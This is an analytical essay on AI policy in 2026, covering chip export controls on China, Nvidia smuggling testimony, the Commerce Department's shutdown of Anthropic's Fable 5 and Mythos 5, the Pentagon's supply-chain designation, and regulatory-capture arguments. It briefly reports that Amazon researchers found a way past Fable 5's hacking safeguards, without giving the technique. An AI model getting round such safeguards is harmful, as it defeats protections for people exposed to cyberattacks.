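Gaps in the controls are part of the explanation. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis for its R1 model, on about 2,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until BIS widened the rules in 2023. Chinese labs have also rented chips in Southeast Asia and distilled American models. And a lab can concentrate its chips on training one good model and accept that it can't serve many customers. In that case, the chip shortage would affect how much AI China can use more than how good its best model is.

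Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the share of text on OpenRouter that Chinese open-weight models process, which rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. This shows that cheap, open models are popular, but it is poor evidence about chip controls because customers outside China can run the models on American chips.

Nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would have been without controls. The coming year should be a better test, because the November rule closed much of the rental market while American labs were making distillation harder. If Chinese models keep pace through 2027, the denial argument will look much weaker.

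### Smuggling and Huang's testimony

Smugglers have also supplied Chinese buyers. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000, which would be more than Huawei has working at Horinger. On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Trump announced the same day that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

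For years Nvidia denied that chip smuggling was much of a problem. When Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps and alongside live lobsters, an Nvidia spokesperson called these accounts "tall tales".

Huang changed his position before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. He said with regret that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want to show it some of the chips in its data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

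Senators also asked about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who US officials say had been in contact with a Chinese spy agency. He denied giving her confidential information and said he didn't believe she was a spy. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and that the Justice Department is investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

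Huang's admission that chips are reaching China is strong evidence, because it hurts his company and contradicts what he said before. His claim that Nvidia followed the rules is much weaker evidence. In his written statement, he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them. A seller that doesn't look closely at its customers could truthfully say the same.

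Senators of both parties accused Nvidia of putting profit first. In opening statements published in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called the flow of chips to China a door that "must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang endanger security for profit. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

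Smuggling shows that some chips get past the controls, but it also suggests that the controls work to some extent. People wouldn't pay smugglers for Nvidia's chips if Huawei's were as good and as easy to get.

### Beijing's own restrictions

Beijing has also kept Nvidia's chips out. In July 2025, soon after the United States allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the chip, which Nvidia denied. The regulator's worry had some basis, since it pointed to proposals in Congress to make chips report their location. But the accusation also helped Huawei, much as American warnings about Huawei had helped its competitors.

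Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten Chinese companies, but in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing then let in small numbers under import licences. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each by November.

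Reuters reported that around 600,000 more chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion would buy only about 90,000 chips at the price of about $27,000 that Reuters had reported earlier. Nvidia may therefore not yet have recorded most of the sales. But even 90,000 H200s would provide slightly more computing power than Horinger.

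On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

### Do controls speed up substitution?

Critics of the controls argue that they push China to replace American technology. Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train others, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The critics say Nvidia's sales would have kept Chinese engineers on American technology and left Huawei with fewer customers to pay for its research. The controls instead give Huawei a captive market, they argue, and in ten years it may have a chip that competes with Nvidia's everywhere.

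The controls have probably helped Huawei in this way, but selling chips now wouldn't necessarily undo the effect. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing discouraged H200 purchases to steer demand towards Chinese chips, even though the H200 was better than any of them. They take this as a sign that China isn't putting the race for advanced AI ahead of every other goal. Beijing's decision also means that it will promote its own chips whatever Washington does. China's plan to make its own semiconductors goes back at least to 2015, years before the chip controls.

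Large-scale sales would help Chinese labs immediately. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, calculated that importing three million H200s in 2026 would add more AI computing power than Chinese factories could supply before 2028 or 2029. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030, so China can't easily make up for missing American chips this decade.

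The disagreement is partly about when the most important advances in AI will come. Someone who expects them within a few years should want to withhold chips now, even if that makes Huawei stronger later, while someone who expects a slow contest over decades should worry more about losing the Chinese market. The risk that China will replace American chips with its own is also a better argument against the chip controls than against the equipment controls, which slow down China's development of those replacements.

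### Judging the controls and the licensed sales

Independent evidence supports the controls more strongly than most of the measures aimed at Chinese models. Epoch AI's estimates, which don't rely on claims by Anthropic or Nvidia, show a real chip shortage in China that American policy helps maintain. The controls also address the threat, though smuggling and rented chips have weakened them. There is much weaker evidence that they have kept Chinese models far behind.

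The controls treat buyers differently depending on where they come from. This is easier to defend than a ban based on where a model was made, because a chip's danger depends largely on who uses it. The exemption for American buyers in Southeast Asia and Brazil is harder to defend, because BIS could offer the same terms to any company that accepts inspections, whatever its nationality.

Some narrower measures might replace parts of the controls. Chips that report their location would make smuggling harder, and Nvidia says it has deployed software to help detect it. Renting computing power to Chinese companies is safer than selling them chips, because the operator can watch for misuse and cut them off. Renting is a good substitute for ordinary business uses but not for training the most advanced models, because the customer keeps any model it trains.

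The controls benefit American labs and cloud companies, but they cost Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, billions of dollars. Powerful incumbents have fought the controls for years, so the policy is unlikely to exist only because industry wanted it.

The licensed sales are harder to justify on security grounds. A tariff doesn't make the H200 any less dangerous in Chinese hands, and if the chip isn't dangerous, there is no security reason to charge one. Nvidia gained directly, and AsiaOne reports that the change followed months of lobbying by Huang. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. This looks more like corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens a rule, than anything in the history of the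 controls themselves. But Trump approved the sales after a summit with Xi Jinping, so he may have been trading chips for something he wanted from China, and might have done so without Huang's lobbying.

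## Security powers used against American AI companies

Nvidia lobbied for months and got a security rule relaxed, but the same government used its security powers against Anthropic. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and the Commerce Department forced its two newest models offline in June. Critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture would have expected it to benefit from these powers, because it is one of the largest AI incumbents and had warned about dangerous AI for years.

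### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was available to everyone and blocked risky hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

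That week, Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Friday, June 12, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. Anthropic replied that other models gave the same help. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived just after 5 p.m., and by 10 p.m. both models were offline.

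The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Lutnick said he worried that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might get the models, but he gave no details. Mayer Brown points out that the regulation he cited concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person in the world.

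Two weeks later, Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists further commitments, including earlier access for government testers and computing power for government research. The company also added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

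Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, a much broader aim than keeping a model away from foreign spies. He also didn't concede that the June 12 letter had been a mistake. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as withdrawing the controls because of the risks "now presented" by the models, so Commerce could presumably reimpose them. The law firm Spencer Fane interprets the outcome similarly in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

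### The evidence against Fable 5

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor software flaws that were already public. After having Amazon's report for two weeks, Anthropic added that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

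If that is right, what Amazon found added almost no risk. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, someone who got past the safeguards on an easy task might have gone on to a hard one. Anthropic says the technique didn't unlock any ability unique to Mythos. An official who had only the company's word for this, and a few hours to decide, could reasonably have wanted a pause.

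Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the government makes its own assessments of such risks and that CAISI does this work for Commerce, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view is accurate, Commerce's own testers thought well of the safeguards that Commerce had treated as an emergency.

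The government may also have had a reason it left out of the letter. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. This episode fits the concern about foreign intelligence in the letter better than Amazon's discovery does, but it would justify controls on Mythos 5 rather than Fable 5.

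### Amazon's part

Amazon had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to hurt it. Amazon had invested $13 billion in the company and planned to add as much as $20 billion, according to GeekWire. It also supplies chips that Anthropic uses to train and run its models, The Decoder notes. A long shutdown would have threatened the investment and the chip business. But Amazon also develops its own Nova models, which compete with Claude.

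Anthropic confirms that Amazon's researchers wrote a report and that the government learned of it before acting. How the government learned of it is less certain, because the accounts come from unnamed people. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery on a June 11 call with White House officials about something else. The sources said the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. One source told Reuters that Jassy was among several tech leaders who had raised concerns, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). The Decoder, citing Axios, reports that at least five other companies contacted officials.

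Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security and that it doesn't share details. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but told Congress that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call".

Nobody has shown that Jassy wanted the government to withdraw the models or that Amazon hoped to slow a competitor. He reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. He would have had little reason to say this if he wanted to single out Anthropic, although people close to Amazon have an obvious reason to repeat it. Amazon's warning deserves more weight than an ordinary competitor's, because a false alarm would have endangered its own investment. But the warning was better evidence of whether the safeguards had a hole than of how much harm anyone could do through it.

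### What customers and competitors did

Other developers used the shutdown in their advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that companies anywhere could download and run themselves. The Japanese lab Sakana offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate".

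Graylin and Rosenwasser see the new releases as responses to the directive. The slogans probably were, but Z.ai must have started training its model before the directive was issued. Some customers were also leaving American models for other reasons. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to save money, according to TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026).

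Still, foreign customers now had a good reason to distrust closed American models, since the US government could cut off access to one in an evening. Lutnick's letter was meant to keep AI from Chinese military intelligence, but one of the first companies to profit from it was a Chinese lab on the Entity List.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI also had to limit a release, though Commerce apparently didn't send it a letter. Mayer Brown reports that on June 26 a developer it doesn't name, evidently OpenAI, said it had previewed its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would first release them to a "small group of trusted partners". The models were GPT-5.6. OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

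OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary. A June 2 executive order set up a process in which developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. But OpenAI had just seen Commerce force a competitor's models offline. According to S&P Global, Kessler later told Congress that BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose developer didn't follow the order's process, and that the labs were now aware of this. Companies that know this can hardly treat the process as optional.

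The limits on GPT-5.6 also count against the theory that OpenAI arranged the action against Anthropic. If it did, its advantage lasted only two weeks before officials restricted its own product.

### Was the June directive justified?

Little independent evidence supports the directive. Amazon and Anthropic both had money at stake, and Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings. On June 18, four members of Congress asked him, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), for the evaluations behind it and the names of the people who had done them. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, had already asked the government to lift the restrictions, Freifeld reports. Not all of them were disinterested, since Nvidia had agreed to invest in Anthropic.

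The directive was unusually effective at cutting off access, because a developer can switch off a closed model everywhere at once. But if GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could do the same things, attackers lost very little. Defenders lost more, since Glasswing partners went without Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

The letter also treated companies unequally, naming one and leaving similar models from others on the market. It treated a Canadian engineer at Anthropic as a greater risk than an American criminal, who would have kept access if the company could have sorted its users by nationality. The members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had held every model to the same standard.

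Officials could have acted more narrowly by giving Anthropic a few days to build the filter that eventually resolved the matter, or by exempting the approved partners from the start. For the longer term, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a control based on technical parameters, so that every developer would know the limit.

Anthropic's competitors in America and abroad benefited, but there is no public evidence that any of them asked for a worldwide shutdown. Officials also benefited by obtaining commitments about future models that went well beyond repairing one safeguard.

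A pause of a few days might have been reasonable, given how little officials knew on June 12 and how bad a mistake could have been. But Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", and Commerce never had to defend it in court while it was in force. According to Harvard Law Review, a customer sued on June 23, arguing that access to a hosted model isn't an export. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a judge may never have to decide whether they were lawful.

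### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Relations between Anthropic and the administration had already broken down over a military contract. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

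That autumn the Pentagon asked to deploy Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. These limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon did with Claude nor stop it.

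On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that Claude is essential to it.

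After Anthropic refused, President Trump told all federal agencies on February 27 to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Until then, the government had used the supply-chain label only against companies from adversary nations, such as Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

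### Two courts disagree

Hegseth's formal designations relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in a court brief, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on sabotage of sensitive military systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
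| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 25, 2026) |
| What came next | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on October 13 |

Lin found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The official who wrote it warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a contract and said that they were "very close". Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied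 it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation, comparing financial harm to "a single private company" with judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, two of the judges seemed doubtful that the court could overrule Hegseth's judgment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In September those two judges ruled against Anthropic, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

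The courts applied different statutes, so both rulings can stand. But the courts disagreed on whether Hegseth had violated the Constitution.

The best argument for the Pentagon is that the military can't depend on a supplier that wants a say in lawful operations. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. The argument is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do. It doesn't justify stopping a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll, as Hegseth's announcement would have done. The designation that survived is narrower, and the D.C. Circuit noted in April that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers.

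The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position. An AI company that limits how the military may use its product now has to worry that officials will treat those limits as a security threat. The case was still going on as of November.

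### Capture and coercion

Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department are better described as coercion than as capture, because officials were mostly trying to influence the company rather than being influenced by it. They used a security power, or the threat of one, to punish Anthropic or to get something from it.

One way to tell capture from coercion is to ask who wanted the measure and who had to give something up to end it. OpenAI benefited from the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, announcing its own Pentagon deal within hours. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI asked for the designation, and some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The evidence falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Nvidia's H20 deal had elements of both capture and coercion, since Nvidia wanted the licences and the government made it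 pay for them.

The evidence of punishment is strongest in the Pentagon case. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" when he announced the ban. A judge found that he had retaliated, though the appeals court saw no constitutional violation in the related case. Trump said after the G7 summit in June that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, but the Pentagon kept defending the designation.

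The June directive looks more like bargaining. The earlier feud may have made officials quicker to act, but several companies had raised concerns, and officials soon limited OpenAI's release as well. The controls ended once Anthropic changed its safeguards and promised closer cooperation. RUSI calls this kind of government influence over what labs sell "capture", and thinks labs are more exposed to it because each has to negotiate alone.

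Coercion can also give incumbents more influence later. When the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a standard for judging how serious it is when someone bypasses a model's safeguards. It makes sense to involve these companies because of their expertise. But if the government adopts their standard, four incumbents will have helped decide when officials may withdraw a smaller competitor's model.

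In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic may have wanted that kind of influence, but if it had controlled the process, it wouldn't have lost its newest models for more than two weeks and its Pentagon contracts for much longer. Its warnings may even have hurt it. Anthropic had said Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, which made it easier for officials to treat a hole in Fable 5's safeguards as an emergency. A lab that exaggerates danger to hold back competitors therefore risks restrictions on its own products, which gives it some reason to be honest.

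The critics' stronger argument is that the process lacks safeguards. Earlier in June, Amodei had endorsed government power to block unsafe releases. Anthropic repeated this on the night of the shutdown, but it wanted a transparent process based on technical facts. Instead, Lutnick acted through a private letter, without public evidence or a hearing. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the action and said that no such review was required. Anthropic had the money and contacts to get its models back in 18 days. A startup might not survive a shutdown that long, and officials could use the same kind of letter against it as a favour to a competitor.

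## Does the regulatory-capture critique hold?

The Fable 5 shutdown hurt Anthropic, the company that critics most often accuse of regulatory capture. That doesn't clear Anthropic of the charge, because a company can try to steer regulation and fail, or argue for powers that officials later use against it.

### What the critics say

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". 404 Media reports that Clark wanted AI companies to be open about what they build and to listen to people's concerns. David Sacks responded by accusing Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup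 ecosystem".

A month later, Anthropic reported that hackers it identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to run an espionage campaign with little human help. Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people who wanted regulatory capture were using "dubious studies so that open-source models are regulated out of existence", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*.

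The espionage case was an odd choice for a campaign against open models, because the hackers had used a closed one. Anthropic could answer that it caught them only because it can see what its customers do. The Stack quotes a critic with a different objection, who thought the report dwelt on how useful Claude was to intruders and gave defenders too little help.

After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Sacks repeated the accusation of regulatory capture, warning against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture" (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). He also wrote that leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. Newcomer reports that more than 200 startups and investors formed a Little Tech Alliance to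 oppose a ban on Chinese models.

The strongest version of the critique can hold even if no one lies. Closed labs know the most about what their models can do, so officials ask them for advice. The labs sincerely fear some dangers, but they most readily notice the ones that call for rules they can accept. Each rule looks reasonable, but together they leave only a few companies able to release advanced models. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes a similar argument about export controls and limited releases. It adds that such controls do little about the weak computer systems that make AI-assisted attacks dangerous.

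For this to be capture, four claims must be true of a particular rule:

1. It would benefit the leading closed labs.
2. The labs seek it for that reason.
3. The government adopts it because of them.
4. It does the public more harm than good.

The critics have spent most of their effort on the first.

### The replies

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. His response didn't address competition. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Dario Amodei also rejected the charge that month and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance.

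Amodei gave a fuller answer on X in August 2026. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or covered only the most advanced models. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026), the source for this account, also cites Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who doesn't work for a lab. Russell likes to say that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. His comparison is a good answer to people who think AI companies are overregulated, but it doesn't show whom a new rule would favour.

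### Would the rules help closed labs?

A safety rule often costs a small company about as much as a large one, since both need someone to write the safety plan, run the tests and deal with the regulator. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a startup with $50 million in annual revenue, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026.

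An exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million would spare the startup entirely. A company just above the threshold would pay 1% of its revenue, a nuisance that would rarely keep it out of the market. Exemptions therefore address most of the objection about compliance costs. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an article from the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls capability thresholds with exemptions "the right structure" but says the labs should not set the thresholds alone.

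Exemptions for small companies don't help Meta or Nvidia, whose open models could hardly meet a rule that demands permanent safeguards. Anthropic says tests should determine whether open models are riskier, and that new training methods, some of which it helped develop, may make open models safer. If those methods work, mandatory testing will favour closed labs much less. Until then, Sacks and LeCun are right that mandatory testing could hurt competitors that release open models.

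A rule that binds only American companies could also hurt the closed labs, because Moonshot could keep releasing models while Anthropic waited for approval. Sacks himself argues that regulation would give China an advantage, which is in tension with the charge that American labs want regulation for profit. Both could be true if a lab gained more from weaker American competitors than it lost to Chinese ones, or if it also got the Chinese models banned. Amodei concedes that effective testing would have to be global and need Beijing's agreement.

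### What the labs spend and ask for

Lobbying disclosures show how much a company spends and on which topics, but not what it asks for. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). Both figures were records. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards.

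If lobbying money alone decided AI policy, OpenAI and Anthropic would usually lose. Anthropic now spends more on lobbying than Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. But in the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million, Amazon $4.4 million and Google $3.6 million, though not all of it on AI (Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025)). According to a count in Fortune (2026), six companies, including both labs, employed 307 federal lobbyists in early 2026, and more than half of them worked for Meta or Google's parent, Alphabet.

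The lobbying filings also leave out political donations. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to President Trump's super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. That is more than 20 times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in its record quarter. The gift doesn't show what Brockman wanted, but anyone who looked only at lobbying records would badly underestimate OpenAI's access.

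Positions that cost a company money are better evidence of its motives. Anthropic gave up military contracts rather than drop its limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude. In September 2025 it stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world, and an executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Its June 2026 proposal to let the government block unsafe releases would tie penalties to global revenue, so the largest companies would face the largest fines.

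Warnings about danger can also hurt a company's own business. The investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei had turned the public against AI and so encouraged opposition to data centres, which Anthropic also needs.

In July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the government to help develop ways to pace the automation of AI research (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. But a slowdown could also protect the leading companies, which may favor it more than the rivals trying to overtake them do.

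The evidence suggests that profit doesn't explain everything Anthropic asks for, but it doesn't prove that the company's motives are pure. The policies it supports on chips and distillation would hurt its competitors, though it may also sincerely believe in them.

It makes little sense to treat the closed labs as one lobby for strict rules, because OpenAI has often worked for weaker ones. In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws as well as restrictions on Chinese models. In Massachusetts, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed different versions of a safety bill. Axios reports that Anthropic's version required independent tests every six months and let the state attorney general sue, while OpenAI's did neither.

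### SB 1047 and SB 53

California provides the best test, because companies had to take public positions on two detailed bills.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that cost more than $100 million to train | Advanced models, with the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety plans, outside audits, a way to shut models down, liability for catastrophic harm | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers |
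| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Didn't endorse it, and asked the state to accept federal or European commitments instead |
| Google and Meta | Opposed it | Trade groups that represent them opposed it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Criticised it |
| Outcome | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it | Newsom signed it |

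OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 alongside Meta. If leading closed labs wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, both companies should have welcomed the bill. They had the money to comply, and it would have been especially difficult for Meta, which published open weights and couldn't control what others did with them.

Anthropic fits the theory only slightly better. Before giving the bill lukewarm support, it asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Those changes made the bill easier on every large developer, including Anthropic, so they look more like an attempt to weaken regulation than to keep competitors out.

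The bill also had supporters outside the industry, including Russell and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who signed a letter for it in August 2024. Their support makes it harder to show that the bill went against the public interest. Other academics, such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, opposed the bill because they expected it to damage open research.

The bill protected startups by covering only the largest and most expensive models. In his veto message, Newsom objected to this limit, arguing that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

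SB 53 fits the capture theory better because Anthropic endorsed it and it passed. Anthropic first published its own safety plan in 2023, so the law required little that the company wasn't already doing. But the law would give an incumbent very little protection from competitors, because it requires little of them too. A company can publish its model's weights and still comply, and the main duties don't apply to startups.

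### What researchers have measured

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Two had worked in Congress, five were researchers, and the rest worked for think tanks, advocacy groups or a foundation. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

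| Channel | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as meetings and lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through universities and researchers | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and company executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that industry would make regulation too weak or prevent it. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One thought the labs hadn't yet built businesses worth protecting, and the other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model might cost a billion dollars.

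The first of these reasons no longer holds, since the labs now earn tens of billions of dollars a year. The second has weakened, because Kimi K3 showed that a cheaper competitor could get close to the leaders. Someone who repeated the interviews today might well hear more about barriers to competition.

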